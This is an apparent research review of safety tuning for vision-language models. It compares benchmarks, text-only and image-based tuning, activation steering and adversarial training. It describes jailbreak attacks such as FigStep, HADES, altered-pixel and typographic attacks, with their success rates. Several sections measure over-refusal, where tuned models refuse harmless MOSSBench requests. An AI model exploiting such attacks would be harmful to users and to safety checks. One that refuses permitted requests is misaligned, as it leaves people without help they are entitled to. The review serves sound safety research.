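Work on newer models supports the idea that failure to recognize the danger is often not the main problem. Xiao and colleagues report a pilot test from September 2026 in which responses were safe 98.3% of the time when the danger was in the text and 53.3% when it was in the image. They then sorted 200 failures of Qwen3-VL-8B by hand, half from VLSBench and half from SIUO, where neither the text nor the image is dangerous alone. In 37% of the failures, the model seemed to overlook the danger in the image. In the other 63%, it responded to the dangerous content but didn't treat it as a reason for caution. With the "mechanical item", for example, the model identified it as a firearm and then gave general advice on swapping the parts.

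Text tuning has a better chance of fixing failures where the model noticed the danger in the picture, since the model has in effect already turned the picture into words. It can't do much about failures where the model missed the danger. The split comes from one model, and the sorting depends on what the response mentions. A model might notice a gun without mentioning it, so 37% is probably an upper estimate of how often it failed to see the danger.

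Xiao and colleagues also looked for a safety signal that could transfer from text to images. They took the model's average internal activations on harmful text that it refused and subtracted its average activations on image-and-text cases where it failed. Adding this difference to the model's activations on the failed cases made it more likely to refuse. The model also became more likely to refuse harmless questions, but at some layers, such as the sixteenth in Qwen3-VL-8B, the effect was much larger on dangerous inputs.

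This shows that a model's internal response to harmful text can be useful when the danger is in a picture. It isn't quite evidence for text-only tuning, because calculating the difference required examples with images, and the method then refines that difference using both dangerous and harmless ones.

*What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) found a similar gap between judgment and behaviour. In one example, a user asks for the best camera settings for photographing moving trains. One picture shows a rail yard from above, and the other shows a view from the track itself. When asked to label the scenes, the small model LFM2.5-VL-3B put the probability of "unsafe" at 1.8% for the first and 70.4% for the second. But when asked only the user's question, it explained shutter speeds and never mentioned the track. More broadly, the two models that were best at ranking such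 scenes gave ordinary answers that barely differed between safe and unsafe scenes.

### Other ways for a benchmark to give away the answer

Barrios and Barrios audited six benchmarks that were newer than the ones Hu and colleagues had criticised, or at least built on different principles, to see what a model could get right without the image. They removed the image and had 14 open models, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters, score each request for danger. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case gets a higher danger score than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The audit could not include VLSBench because it has no safe cases to compare with the unsafe ones.

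| November 2026, median AUROC of 14 models | Image removed | With image |
|---|---|---|
| HoliSafe | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| MOSSBench and SIUO combined | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| ASIMOV | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| MSSBench, embodied tasks | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| MSSBench, chat | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| VSCBench | 0.50 | 0.79 |

On HoliSafe, the typical model did no worse without the image than with it. (The medians in the last column come from the models' individual scores.) This may be by design, since HoliSafe and ASIMOV often pair a single image with both a safe request and an unsafe one, so that the request makes the difference. But a high score on such a test is weak evidence that a model can find danger in a picture, and a developer who tuned on text and tested on HoliSafe could be badly misled.

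The last two benchmarks use the same request for the safe scene and the unsafe one, so the text can't reveal which is which. This worked for VSCBench, where the audit found no other shortcut. In MSSBench's chat questions, however, the unsafe images tend to be larger, and a rule that calls an image unsafe if its longer side exceeds 640 pixels is right in 82.3% of cases. Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 clearly beat the rule, with 88.4%. Even if a model doesn't use image size, a score of 80% means little when size alone is enough to get 82.3%. Barrios and Barrios released a corrected set of 88 pairs on which the size rule does no better than chance. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.0% on it.

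MSSBench also reuses images. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports that its 1,200 samples contain only 578 distinct images, and that each image appears with more than one pair of requests. A detector trained on part of the benchmark and tested on the rest will therefore be tested on some of the images it was trained on. One such detector detected 88.0% of unsafe cases when the training and test sets shared images, and 29.9% when they didn't.

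These problems suggest that VLSBench needs harmless counterparts to its harmful image-question pairs. Each counterpart should keep the question and change the picture, and the new pictures should match the old ones in source and format. The contrasting pictures of Wu and colleagues meet the first of these requirements. *EviSafe* (2026) describes another benchmark, MM-SafetyBench++, that pairs unsafe inputs with minimally edited safe versions. The paper also proposes recording which evidence in the text and image should determine the response, then changing that evidence to see whether the response changes. A model that refuses because of an odd phrase would fail that test, even with a perfect safety rate.

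### Learning to reason about safety from text

The text tuning of Hu and colleagues taught models to respond safely, but not to work out why a request was dangerous. Training on written reasoning might carry over better. A model that has learned to reason about what could go wrong if somebody followed its advice could, in principle, do the same for a picture, as long as it can describe the picture to itself. This would address the 63% of failures in which Qwen3-VL-8B responded to the dangerous object but continued anyway.

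The Qwen Team found that training on text-only outputs improved their smaller models' reasoning about images, which gives some reason for optimism about text-only safety tuning. Methods for teaching safety reasoning have concentrated on text, as *MSR-Align* (2025) notes of deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason from written safety rules, and of STAR-1, a data set for the same purpose. To remedy this, *MSR-Align* adds images to the training. *Think in Safety* (2025) also uses training examples that contain images, but has a text-only model, DeepSeek-R1, write the reasoning for them.

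The obvious experiment is to train Qwen2-VL-7B on text-only safety reasoning, test it on VLSBench and compare the result with the 67.42% from plain text tuning. Few, if any, such results seem to have been published, and comparisons between existing reasoning and non-reasoning models are a poor substitute. *DeepSight* (2026) reports that reasoning models averaged a safety rate of 56.3% on tests with images, against 53.8% for non-reasoning models, while reasoning brought no significant advantage on text. The 2.5-point difference could have many causes, including the models' size and age. Still, a difference this small makes it unlikely that general reasoning ability, without safety training, closes the gap found on VLSBench.

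## Training models to reason about danger that only the combination reveals

VLSBench's questions don't mention the danger, but its pictures often show something dangerous in itself, such as a firearm. In other cases, neither the picture nor the text is alarming alone. An example from *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) pairs a picture looking down from a rooftop with the words "encourage exploring new worlds". Together they suggest that the user may be thinking of jumping, and a cheerful reply could do great harm.

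A filter that checks the image and the text separately can't detect danger that comes only from their combination. The model has to connect the two and work out what could happen if the user followed its answer.

### The SIUO benchmark

The same paper introduced SIUO, a benchmark made up entirely of such cases. Its creators wrote 167 of them by hand, in nine areas that include self-harm, crime and privacy. They also had GPT-4o draft questions for a sample of 2,000 images, but only 102 of its 1,019 drafts passed their checks. The safety filter on Azure's GPT-4V service rated about 95% of the inputs as safe, so the parts do pass as harmless in an automatic check.

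In 2024, people judged 15 models' answers to the hand-written cases. GPT-4V did best, with 53% safe answers, and 13 of the models scored below 50%. Those models are all out of date, but researchers still use the benchmark to test safety tuning.

Most of them now use a language model as the judge. In SIUO's test of this approach, GPT-4V's safety judgments matched people's 82% of the time. That is about 30 disagreements in 167 cases, so a gap of a few points between two tuning methods means little.

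### What earlier tuning missed

*Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, which Yi Ding and three colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, argues that earlier safety data don't adequately teach visual reasoning. Text-only data can't teach a model anything about pictures. Image-and-text data like VLGuard teach it to refuse when an image shows certain things, but not to work out what a request would lead to.

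Ding and colleagues tested this on the chat questions of MSSBench, which pair each request with a safe scene, where the model should help, and a dangerous one, where it should warn. A model that warns at random can do well on one kind of scene only by doing badly on the other. The last column of the table therefore subtracts the share of safe scenes the model got wrong from the share of dangerous scenes it got right. Random warnings score about 0, and a perfect model scores 100.

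| InternVL2.5-8B, a model of 2024 | Dangerous scene, % right | Safe scene, % right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 3.0 | 99.7 | 2.7 |
| Text-only tuning | 1.0 | 99.3 | 0.3 |
| VLGuard, original refusals | 60.3 | 63.3 | 23.7 |
| VLGuard, answers rewritten with reasoning | 35.4 | 88.3 | 23.8 |
| Two images, with reasoning | 40.0 | 87.7 | 27.7 |
| Two images, answers opening with an apology | 72.7 | 43.7 | 16.3 |
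| Same subjects as text only | 14.7 | 99.0 | 13.7 |

Text-only tuning didn't help here. Tuning on VLGuard's original refusals made the model warn far more often, but the model also failed more than a third of the safe scenes. When Ding and colleagues replaced the safe pictures with a blank white image, the model refused 49% of the requests, up from 43% with the real pictures. They conclude that it had become more likely to refuse whenever an image was present and hadn't learned to recognise harmful intent.

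That is slightly overstated, because the model still warned much more often in dangerous scenes than in safe ones. By this measure, it told them apart as well as the version trained on reasoning. It also refused 38% of the harmless requests when they came with no image, so it had become more likely to refuse requests in general. Qwen2-VL-7B's refusals were more specific to images. It refused 42% of the requests when they came with a white image and 18% when they came as text alone.

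Barrios and Barrios separate how well a model ranks scenes by danger from where it starts to warn. On the MSSBench chat questions, 12 of their 14 open models picked the more dangerous of two scenes more often than they labelled single scenes correctly. Picking one of two is easier, so some gap is normal. But for the two best models, moving the warning threshold would have closed 32% to 45% of the gap. Tuning on stock refusals seems to move the threshold a long way. It matters more whether a tuning method also improves the ranking, and a safety rate on harmful inputs alone can't measure that.

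### Two images and written reasoning

As a remedy, Ding and colleagues propose a data set called MIS (Multi-Image Safety). Each example has two images and a question that links them. One picture might show a camera and the other a bedroom, which together suggest secret filming. A larger model, InternVL2.5-78B, wrote the training responses. Each response contains a description of both pictures, then reasoning about how the request would use them, and finally a safe answer.

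The group used supervised fine-tuning to train four models from 2024 on about 4,000 of these examples and 500 ordinary questions. InternVL2.5-8B gave unsafe answers to 84.5% of the harder MIS test questions, in which neither picture shows anything explicitly harmful, before tuning and 0.2% after.

SIUO is a better test of transfer, because MIS contains no material from it.

| SIUO, % safe | Before tuning | Text-only tuning | VLGuard with reasoning | Two images with reasoning |
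|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 24.9 | 20.6 | 64.2 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 22.2 | 23.4 | 40.5 | 50.0 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 18.0 | 31.7 | 49.7 | 38.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 26.3 | 22.2 | 44.9 | 46.1 |

Tuning on MIS removed 62% of failures on SIUO for InternVL, but only 36% for Qwen2-VL and about a quarter for the other two models. It removed nearly all failures on the MIS test, so these shares are approximately the transfer ratios.

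### What the reasoning and the second image each contribute

The evidence that training with two images per example works better than training with one is weak. VLGuard has only one image per example, but when its answers were rewritten to include reasoning, models trained on it did nearly as well on SIUO as those trained on MIS, averaging 49.8% against 51.4% across the four models. MIS was ahead by seven points for InternVL, the model on which Ding and colleagues base their main claims, but behind by 11 for MiniCPM-V. The two data sets also differ in size and subject, so even a consistent lead for MIS wouldn't have shown that the second image was responsible.

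Including images in the training data matters more. Ding and colleagues also trained InternVL on the original text questions behind the MIS examples, without the pictures. This is close to the missing experiment on text-only safety reasoning, though with a different model and benchmark. The model scored 37.7% on SIUO, well above the 20.6% from ordinary text tuning but far below the 71.3% from the full data. So learning to reason about danger in text probably carries over to pictures to some extent, and training with pictures adds a good deal.

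The closest thing to an ablation of the reasoning is a version of MIS in which GPT-4o rewrote the responses to begin with "I'm sorry", though the paper doesn't specify how much of the reasoning remained. The SIUO score changed by only about five answers, to 68.3%. But on MSSBench, the share of safe scenes that the model handled correctly fell from 87.7% to 43.7%. Replacing VLGuard's stock refusals with reasoned answers raised that share from 63.3% to 88.3%. The reasoned responses made the models less likely to refuse harmless requests, but did much less to help them find danger.

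Even this may depend more on how the answer is phrased than on reasoning. Ding and colleagues also tuned MiMo-VL-7B-RL, a 2025 model that reasons before it answers, and added a generated thought process to every training example. Trained with VLGuard's original refusals after the reasoning, the model correctly handled 30% of dangerous scenes and 79% of safe ones. Trained with answers that explained the danger, it correctly handled 29% and 98%. Both training sets included reasoning, so the improvement on safe scenes must come from the answers.

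Prompting Qwen2-VL to reason, without tuning it, left most of its answers to the easier MIS questions unsafe. Telling it to think step by step raised the rate of unsafe answers from 90% to 96%, perhaps because it wrote more detailed answers to requests it hadn't recognised as harmful. Telling it to judge the request's safety first lowered the rate to 71%.

### General ability and harmless lookalikes

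MIS tuning did not harm general ability. InternVL's average over five benchmarks rose from 60.5% to 61.3%, and the other three models gained between 0.4 and 0.7 points. VLGuard with reasoning lowered InternVL's average to 58.5%, but adding the same 500 ordinary questions that MIS tuning used raised it to 60.1%. Qwen2-VL also did worse with VLGuard than with MIS, but its VLGuard training used five times the learning rate, so the comparison is unfair to VLGuard.

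Ding and colleagues' method made InternVL refuse more harmless requests, which contradicts their claim that it eliminates the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. On MOSSBench, a set of 300 harmless requests that look risky, the model refused 5.7% before tuning and 20.3% afterwards, an increase of about 44 requests. The rate after tuning was still much lower than the 87.3% with VLGuard and somewhat lower than the 26.7% with text-only tuning.

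The lower score on MSSBench's safe scenes is easier to excuse. In one case, the picture shows a young child with a tennis racket, and the user asks how to improve their grip. The tuned model gives useful tips and adds that the advice should suit a child's age. The judge marks the answer as a failure because it contains a warning, although most parents would be happy with it.

### Rewarding answers that are both safe and helpful

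*Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (Deng, Xing and colleagues, September 2026) addresses the over-refusal directly. The study counts a response as a success only if it is both fully safe and reasonably helpful, so a model that refuses everything scores badly.

They start with two copies of Qwen3-VL-4B. The teacher copy sees the image m, the request x and a written note z about the user's likely intent. The student copy sees only m and x. The student writes a response y, and training then brings its prediction at each token closer to the teacher's by minimising

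L = (1/T) Σₜ KL( q(· | m, x, z, y₍<ₜ₎) ‖ p(· | m, x, y₍<ₜ₎) ).

Here T is the length of the response, q and p are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next token, and KL measures how much q and p differ. The student learns to respond as though it had read the note. At deployment it needs neither the note nor a separate reasoning step. The training set has 1,447 safety examples and 2,500 ordinary conversations.

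The quality of the notes was crucial. Notes from an existing data set often contained guesses about bad motives that neither the image nor the text supported. When the group gave these notes to the untuned model, the share of responses that refused in the first sentence rose from 12.9% to 45.0%. The group therefore wrote new notes that keep to visible evidence and leave uncertain points open. With the new notes, 12.1% of responses opened with a refusal, and successes rose from 25.0% to 41.7%.

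The next table shows how the tuned students did without any notes. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the responses without knowing which model had written them.

| September 2026, % both safe and helpful | SIUO and HoliSafe | MSSBench | MOSSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 43.9 | 39.0 | 29.3 |
| VLGuard | 40.8 | 32.5 | 8.0 |
| *Think in Safety* data | 45.9 | 35.7 | 29.0 |
| SPA-VL | 50.3 | 35.5 | 36.3 |
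| Teacher with the old notes | 41.7 | 38.0 | 12.6 |
| Teacher with new notes, shuffled | 43.6 | 35.5 | 31.0 |
| Teacher with new notes | 53.5 | 39.0 | 37.0 |

The method removed 17% of the failures on SIUO and HoliSafe and 11% on MOSSBench. These gains are modest but encouraging, because the model improved on both dangerous combinations and harmless lookalikes, which it couldn't have done just by refusing more. General ability held up, scoring 53.3 overall before tuning and 54.5 after. The *Think in Safety* data, which contain written safety reasoning, barely helped. Shuffling the notes between examples removed the gain on SIUO and HoliSafe, so the student must have learned from the case-specific details in the notes.

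The new method's lead over other methods is less impressive. Training on SPA-VL, an older preference data set, came within two answers of the new method on MOSSBench and within about three points on SIUO and HoliSafe, though it required 30,000 preference pairs.

The combined score for SIUO and HoliSafe is also hard to interpret. It covers 767 inputs, and if SIUO contributed its 167 hand-written cases, the other 600 came from HoliSafe. Barrios and Barrios found that models could rank HoliSafe requests by danger about as well without the image as with it. Much of the gain could therefore come from handling suspiciously worded requests better. The lack of any gain on MSSBench, whose chat questions pair the same request with a safe and an unsafe scene, fits this explanation. Separate scores for SIUO and HoliSafe would help to settle the question.

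### Training on near-identical images

In October 2026, Wu and colleagues instead paired each question with two contrasting pictures, using an image-editing model to make one from the other. Some edits removed a danger and others introduced one, so traces of editing don't reveal which picture is dangerous. When a model rated the safety of the questions from 1 to 5, the average was 3.8 without a picture, 4.3 with the safe picture and 2.5 with the dangerous picture.

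The next table shows safety rates before tuning and after both training stages. VLSU is another benchmark of combined image-and-text danger.

| October 2026, % safe before and after | SIUO | VLSBench | VLSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 91.2 → 98.8 | 80.1 → 96.5 | 77.8 → 98.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.4 → 98.8 | 81.9 → 96.4 | 86.1 → 97.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 98.2 → 98.8 | 95.3 → 98.3 | 94.4 → 97.7 |

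Papers report very different scores for the same model before tuning. Wu and colleagues give untuned Qwen2-VL-7B 91% on SIUO, while Ding and colleagues give it 22%. On VLSBench, Wu and colleagues report 80% and Hu and colleagues report 14%. The choice of judge probably explains the difference. In SIUO's standard procedure, the judge receives a description of the danger and a reference answer, so a response that misses the danger fails. Wu and colleagues instead used SingGuard-8B, a safety classifier, and counted any response it classified as harmless. A cheerful reply about exploring new worlds would probably pass. This is the "safe by accident" problem again, and it leaves almost no room to measure improvement on SIUO, where Qwen3-VL-8B gains only one answer after tuning.

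SingGuard-8B was also one of three models that voted on which training inputs were dangerous. The tuned models may have partly learned what this classifier labels as harmful, which would inflate their scores when it is used to evaluate them.

The results on harmless lookalikes, from MOSSBench and the harmless part of VLSU, are more convincing because a different model judged them. Wu and colleagues report lower over-refusal than with the other preference data sets they tried. Removing the picture pairs, or replacing the contrasting picture with a random crop of the original, worsened the balance between safety and over-refusal, most clearly at high safety levels. So the contrast between the pictures seems to add something beyond the preferred responses. General ability changed by a point or less on all three models.

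None of the reported tests pairs the same request with different pictures. Wu and colleagues cite two benchmarks that do, MSSBench and VSCBench, and either would have shown whether the tuned models respond differently when only the scene changes. When Barrios and Barrios tested 14 open models with identical requests on simulated household scenes from MSSBench, every model stayed near chance, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

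Good pairs are hard to make, though. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) describes 60 pairs of images that are meant to differ in one place, but only 14 are identical everywhere else. In the other 46, the editing software also changed something outside the intended area, and a model might react to that change.

Matched examples can also help without tuning. In *Counterfactual Neighborhood Risk Fields*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare a model's internal activations on harmless and harmful versions of similar requests, and use the differences to decide which new requests need a second check. Across five kinds of attack, the method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average rate of safe responses from about 56% to 89%. But the share of MOSSBench requests that the model didn't refuse fell from 72% to 59%, and the other two models tested also refused more. Matching harmless and harmful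 examples evidently doesn't prevent over-refusal by itself.

### New kinds of danger or new examples

SIUO differs from the MIS training data in content and in having one image per question instead of two. The two also differ in how much the text reveals. Ding and colleagues put examples whose text still revealed a harmful intent into the training set and kept those with neutral text for testing. The models therefore improved on requests with neutral text after training on requests whose text revealed the intent, which is a limited form of transfer.

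Safety training on single images also reduced unsafe answers to image pairs, even though it included no dangerous combinations of two images. Training on VLGuard with reasoning cut Qwen2-VL's unsafe answers on the harder MIS questions from 89% to 22%, a 75% reduction. The reductions for MiniCPM-V and LLaVA-OneVision were 71% and 80%.

Results are mixed on the tests least like the MIS data. For InternVL, the tuning removed 98% of the failures on FigStep, where the harmful request is written in the image, and 83% on JailbreakV. It removed 62% on text-only AdvBench requests with a string added to prevent refusals, the same share as on SIUO. It removed only 38% on MSSBench's dangerous scenes, even though these resemble the MIS examples more closely than FigStep does. Resemblance to the training data is therefore a poor guide here to how well the tuning carries over. A FigStep request is openly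 harmful once the model has read it, but with an MSSBench scene the model still has to work out what might go wrong.

Some of these tests also share subjects with the training data. Ding and colleagues drew the harmful subjects for MIS from several existing benchmarks, including AdvBench and VLSBench. They found that the tuned model still handled privacy and self-harm well after they removed both subjects from the training data, but they checked this partly on VLSBench.

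SIUO mostly tests the two 2026 methods on new examples of what they were trained on, pictures and requests that become dangerous only together. Good results therefore show that the training carries over to new scenes. JailBreakV is less like Wu and colleagues' training data, and their tuning helped Qwen2-VL much less there.

HoliSafe would allow a more direct test. According to *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026), it labels the image, the text and their combination separately, giving five categories, including one where only the combination is unsafe. A developer could leave that category out of the training data and then test on it. *Reading, Not Manipulating* uses 1,000 training examples from every category, so its HoliSafe scores measure performance on categories the model has already seen. None of these tuning studies reports results on false assumptions or wrong hints, where a model must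 also compare what the user wrote with what the picture shows.

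## Training against altered pixels and testing on other deceptions

The tuning methods so far mostly change how a model responds to an image's content. Adversarial training instead aims to keep the model's interpretation of the image stable. Developers train the model on images with small changes chosen to cause errors, so that such changes gradually lose their effect. The method is designed for altered pixels, and it isn't obvious that it should help against any other category of deception.

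### The min-max objective

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, write the objective in its simplest form:

min_θ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L( f_θ(x + δ), y ).

Here x is an image, y is the right answer, and δ is a change to the pixels of size at most ε. The model f has weights θ, and the loss L measures how wrong its answer is. The inner maximization finds the allowed change that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce the loss in that worst case.

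The limit usually applies to each colour value separately. These values run from 0 to 255, so with ε = 4/255 each can change by at most 4. The objective rewards the model for giving the same right answer after the change as before it, and has no term for harm.

### Robust CLIP

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, applied this idea to CLIP, the image encoder in LLaVA-1.5 and many other models of the time. They trained only the encoder and left the connecting layer and the language model alone. Their loss, called FARE, needs no labels:

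L(φ, x) = max_{‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε} ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖².

φ₀ is the original encoder, φ is the one in training, and z is an altered version of the image x. Training keeps the new encoder's output on the altered image close to the original encoder's output on the unaltered one. The rest of LLaVA had learned to work with the original outputs, so the new encoder can simply replace the old one.

An earlier method, TeCoA, trained the encoder to sort altered pictures into the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which distorted its output on other subjects. When training limited pixel changes to 4/255, LLaVA answered 63.2% of ordinary VQAv2 questions correctly with the TeCoA encoder and 68.3% with the FARE encoder.

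The group trained two FARE encoders, one against pixel changes of up to 2/255, which a viewer can't see, and one against changes of up to 4/255, which a careful viewer might notice. Training took about 0.2% of the computation originally used to train CLIP.

| LLaVA-1.5 7B, 2024 | Original encoder | FARE, 2/255 | FARE, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2, unaltered images, % correct | 74.5 | 71.7 | 68.3 |
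| VQAv2, altered by up to 2/255, % correct | 2.9 | 34.9 | 40.7 |
| VQAv2, altered by up to 4/255, % correct | 0.0 | 23.0 | 30.5 |
| TextVQA, unaltered images, % correct | 37.1 | 31.9 | 27.6 |
| Model outputs the attacker's sentence (4/255), % | 100 | 2.0 | 0 |
| POPE, F1 score | 84.5 | 80.8 | 76.3 |

The training protects well against attacks that try to make the model output a particular sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks. All 150 attempts worked on the original model, and none worked on the model with the more strongly trained encoder. That encoder was less effective against attacks that only try to make the answer wrong, removing 30.5% of the failures on VQAv2 at 4/255.

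Training the encoder to disregard small changes also reduced accuracy on unaltered images, by about 8% of its original value on VQAv2 and by about a quarter on TextVQA, where the model has to read text in the picture. The drop was probably larger on TextVQA because the encoder lost some fine detail, which the model needs to read letters.

### Hallucination and harmful answers

Schlarmann and colleagues present lower hallucination as a benefit of FARE, but it is lower only relative to TeCoA. On POPE's yes/no questions about objects, both FARE encoders did worse than the original encoder. The F1 score combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects it finds. With the 4/255 encoder, F1 fell from 84.5 to 76.3 out of 100, so training against altered pixels hurt performance on this test.

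*Robust-LLaVA* (2025) found a similar drop with FARE, from 86.3 to 77.7. It also tested captioning on pictures with simulated snow, frost, fog, blur and noise. The original encoder did best on every kind, and the FARE encoder's captioning score fell by more than half on several of them, so stability under tiny, carefully chosen changes evidently doesn't carry over to these distortions.

These losses may be avoidable. Wang and colleagues trained CLIP adversarially from scratch on web-scale data, and used adversarial training again when teaching LLaVA to follow instructions. They report that their models hallucinate far less than LLaVA models with TeCoA or FARE encoders, and are nearly as accurate as ordinary models on unaltered images. But adversarial training takes five to ten times as much computation as ordinary training, which is why the earlier groups had only adapted a finished encoder.

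For harmful answers, Schlarmann and colleagues paired altered images with 40 harmful requests. The alterations were much larger than in training.

| Harmful requests answered, out of 40 | Unaltered image | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original encoder | 12 | 24 | 28 | 36 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 23 |

At 16/255, the alterations added 12 harmful answers with the original encoder and only two with FARE. Even at 64/255, sixteen times the limit used in training, FARE removed more than half of the added harm. But it didn't prevent the 12 or 13 harmful answers that LLaVA gave without any attack, so it only brought the model back to its ordinary, low level of safety. Schlarmann and colleagues call the test preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness, since stronger attacks may follow.

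### Why readable text is a different problem

The FARE loss trains the encoder to match the original encoder's output for the same image. If an image contains a legible request for something dangerous, the original output already conveyed that request, so a perfectly trained encoder would still pass it to the language model. The encoder has encoded the image correctly, and the failure is in how the language model responds. Black letters also differ from a white background by up to 255 steps per colour value, far outside the range of changes used in training.

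The meaning of words in an image can reach the language model even when the model can't transcribe them. Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Seeing the Threat*, showed LLaVA-1.5 an image of a written request from FigStep, which the model couldn't transcribe. But when they looked up the word nearest to each image token in the language model's vocabulary, the results included "method", "illegal" and "organ".

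When Wang and colleagues attacked their own adversarially trained LLaVA through its pixels, the alterations came to resemble readable text, which fits this argument. Words apparently still worked after meaningless noise had stopped working. They observed this in examples and did not measure how often it happened.

### How well pixel training protects against readable text

The measured results mostly support the argument. *E²AT* (2025) reports tests of encoders trained like Robust CLIP. FigStep's success rate fell only from 36% to 34% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 42% to 38% on Bunny, a smaller model. On mPLUG-Owl2, however, it fell from 32% to 4%.

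The paper attributes mPLUG-Owl2's strong results on image-based attacks to its original training, which trained the encoder together with the rest of the model. Adversarial training may instead have left mPLUG-Owl2 unable to read the requests. Its accuracy on general questions fell from 65.0% to 58.4%, but Bunny's fell by about as much, so the drop doesn't show whether mPLUG-Owl2 lost the ability to read text in images. Asking the trained model to copy out harmless text from images would show whether it did.

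*Robust-LLaVA* lets us compare altered pixels with HADES, an attack that combines readable harmful text with a harmful picture. The altered-pixel test counts toxic outputs from 1,200 prompts. Sim-CLIP is another adversarially trained version of CLIP, and the last two rows are for models with larger encoders adversarially trained on ImageNet.

| LLaVA-1.5, 2025 | Altered pixels: toxic outputs | HADES: % harmful | Failures removed, pixels | Failures removed, HADES | Transfer ratio | TextVQA, unaltered, % |
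|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 503 | 62.4 | – | – | – | 44.1 |
| FARE | 299 | 55.9 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 33.4 |
| Sim-CLIP | 422 | 55.8 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 24.9 |
| ViT-G | 137 | 48.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 24.3 |
| ViT-H | 272 | 45.4 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 25.1 |

Sim-CLIP has the highest ratio only because it did so poorly on altered pixels. The share of failures removed on HADES is more informative, and it never exceeds 27%. *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports two more HADES results for FARE, in which the failure rate fell from 84.0% to 74.5% and from 96.0% to 77.0%, removing 11% and 20% of the failures.

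Part of this small benefit may come from worse reading. All four adversarially trained encoders lowered accuracy on TextVQA, and the model can't answer a request it can't read. Worse reading can't be the whole explanation, since Sim-CLIP reads about as badly as the two larger encoders but protected less well. HADES also includes a harmful picture, so the results don't isolate the effect of the text.

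The direct tests all use older models. Research from 2026 on readable text in images instead tries to weaken the influence of the text itself. It mostly concerns wrong labels, such as the name of one object written across a photograph of another. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that irrelevant words pull CLIP's output towards their own meaning. Intervening in the responsible parts of the encoder, without any training, substantially improved several vision-language models' answers when misleading text was present. An earlier method of this kind, *Dyslexify* (2025), switches off the parts of CLIP that pass on written words. It improved performance on images with misleading text by up to 22.06% and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by less than 1%.

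Ignoring text in images makes sense for an encoder that classifies skin lesions, one of the uses that *Dyslexify* demonstrates, but not for an assistant that reads documents or operates a computer. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) offers a more flexible encoder that can be instructed in writing to attend to the text or ignore it. Somebody still has to know beforehand which text deserves attention, and when the task is to read a document, a harmful request in it looks as relevant as a harmless one.

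### ProEAT trains refusals as well

*E²AT* proposes a broader method, also called ProEAT. It trains the connecting layer and the language model together, on images altered by up to 8/255 and on harmful questions with altered text. The loss is a weighted sum of two main parts,

L = w₁ · [−log P(y | x, t)] + w₂ · [−log P(refusal | x′, t′)].

The first part of the training objective keeps the model giving the right answer y to an ordinary image x and text t. The second makes a refusal more likely when both the image x′ and the text t′ are altered. During training, the weights on the two parts shift towards whichever has recently had the larger loss, and a further term keeps the model close to a reference version. Unlike Robust CLIP, this method combines robustness tuning with safety tuning.

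The next table shows how often attacks on LLaVA-1.5 succeeded. The first three kinds manipulate the wording of a request, and the last two put harmful content into the image.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 2025, % successful | No defence | Robust CLIP | VLGuard | ProEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text: logic | 64 | 68 | 5 | 0 |
| Text: persuasion | 25 | 28 | 1 | 1 |
| Text: fixed templates | 69 | 64 | 50 | 8 |
| Image: FigStep | 36 | 34 | 0 | 18 |
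| Image: pictures related to the request | 32 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

Robust CLIP changes only the image encoder, so, as expected, it made almost no difference to the text-based attacks. ProEAT removed 88% to 100% of the failures on those attacks and half of the failures on FigStep. But VLGuard, whose training images had no altered pixels, stopped FigStep completely. Teaching the model to refuse may therefore explain much of ProEAT's success on images.

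Tests on Bunny support the same conclusion. FigStep attacks succeeded 14% of the time against a version trained without altered images, and 0%, 14% and 23% of the time against three versions trained with different amounts of alteration. Strangely, the altered images seemed to matter more for text attacks. Without them, 40% of the logic attacks and 45% of the template attacks succeeded, compared with at most 7% in the other three versions. Perhaps the harder examples made refusal more general, though each version had only one pass through the training data and the differences could be partly chance.

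The size of ProEAT's benefit is uncertain because the paper gives three inconsistent sets of results. FigStep's success rate on the tuned LLaVA is 18%, 7% or 4%, and the rate for related pictures is 0%, 27% or 16%. General accuracy is 57.7% in all three sets, so they seem to describe the same model. Depending on which figures are right, the tuning removed 50% to 89% of FigStep failures and 16% to 100% of failures on related pictures.

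General accuracy was 54.5% before tuning, so ProEAT didn't obviously harm the model. A version trained on one fixed refusal sentence dropped to 50.5%, and the paper reports that it refused legitimate questions. The main version's higher accuracy is reassuring, but it was measured on general questions, which are a poor test for over-refusal.

### How rankings change between kinds of attack

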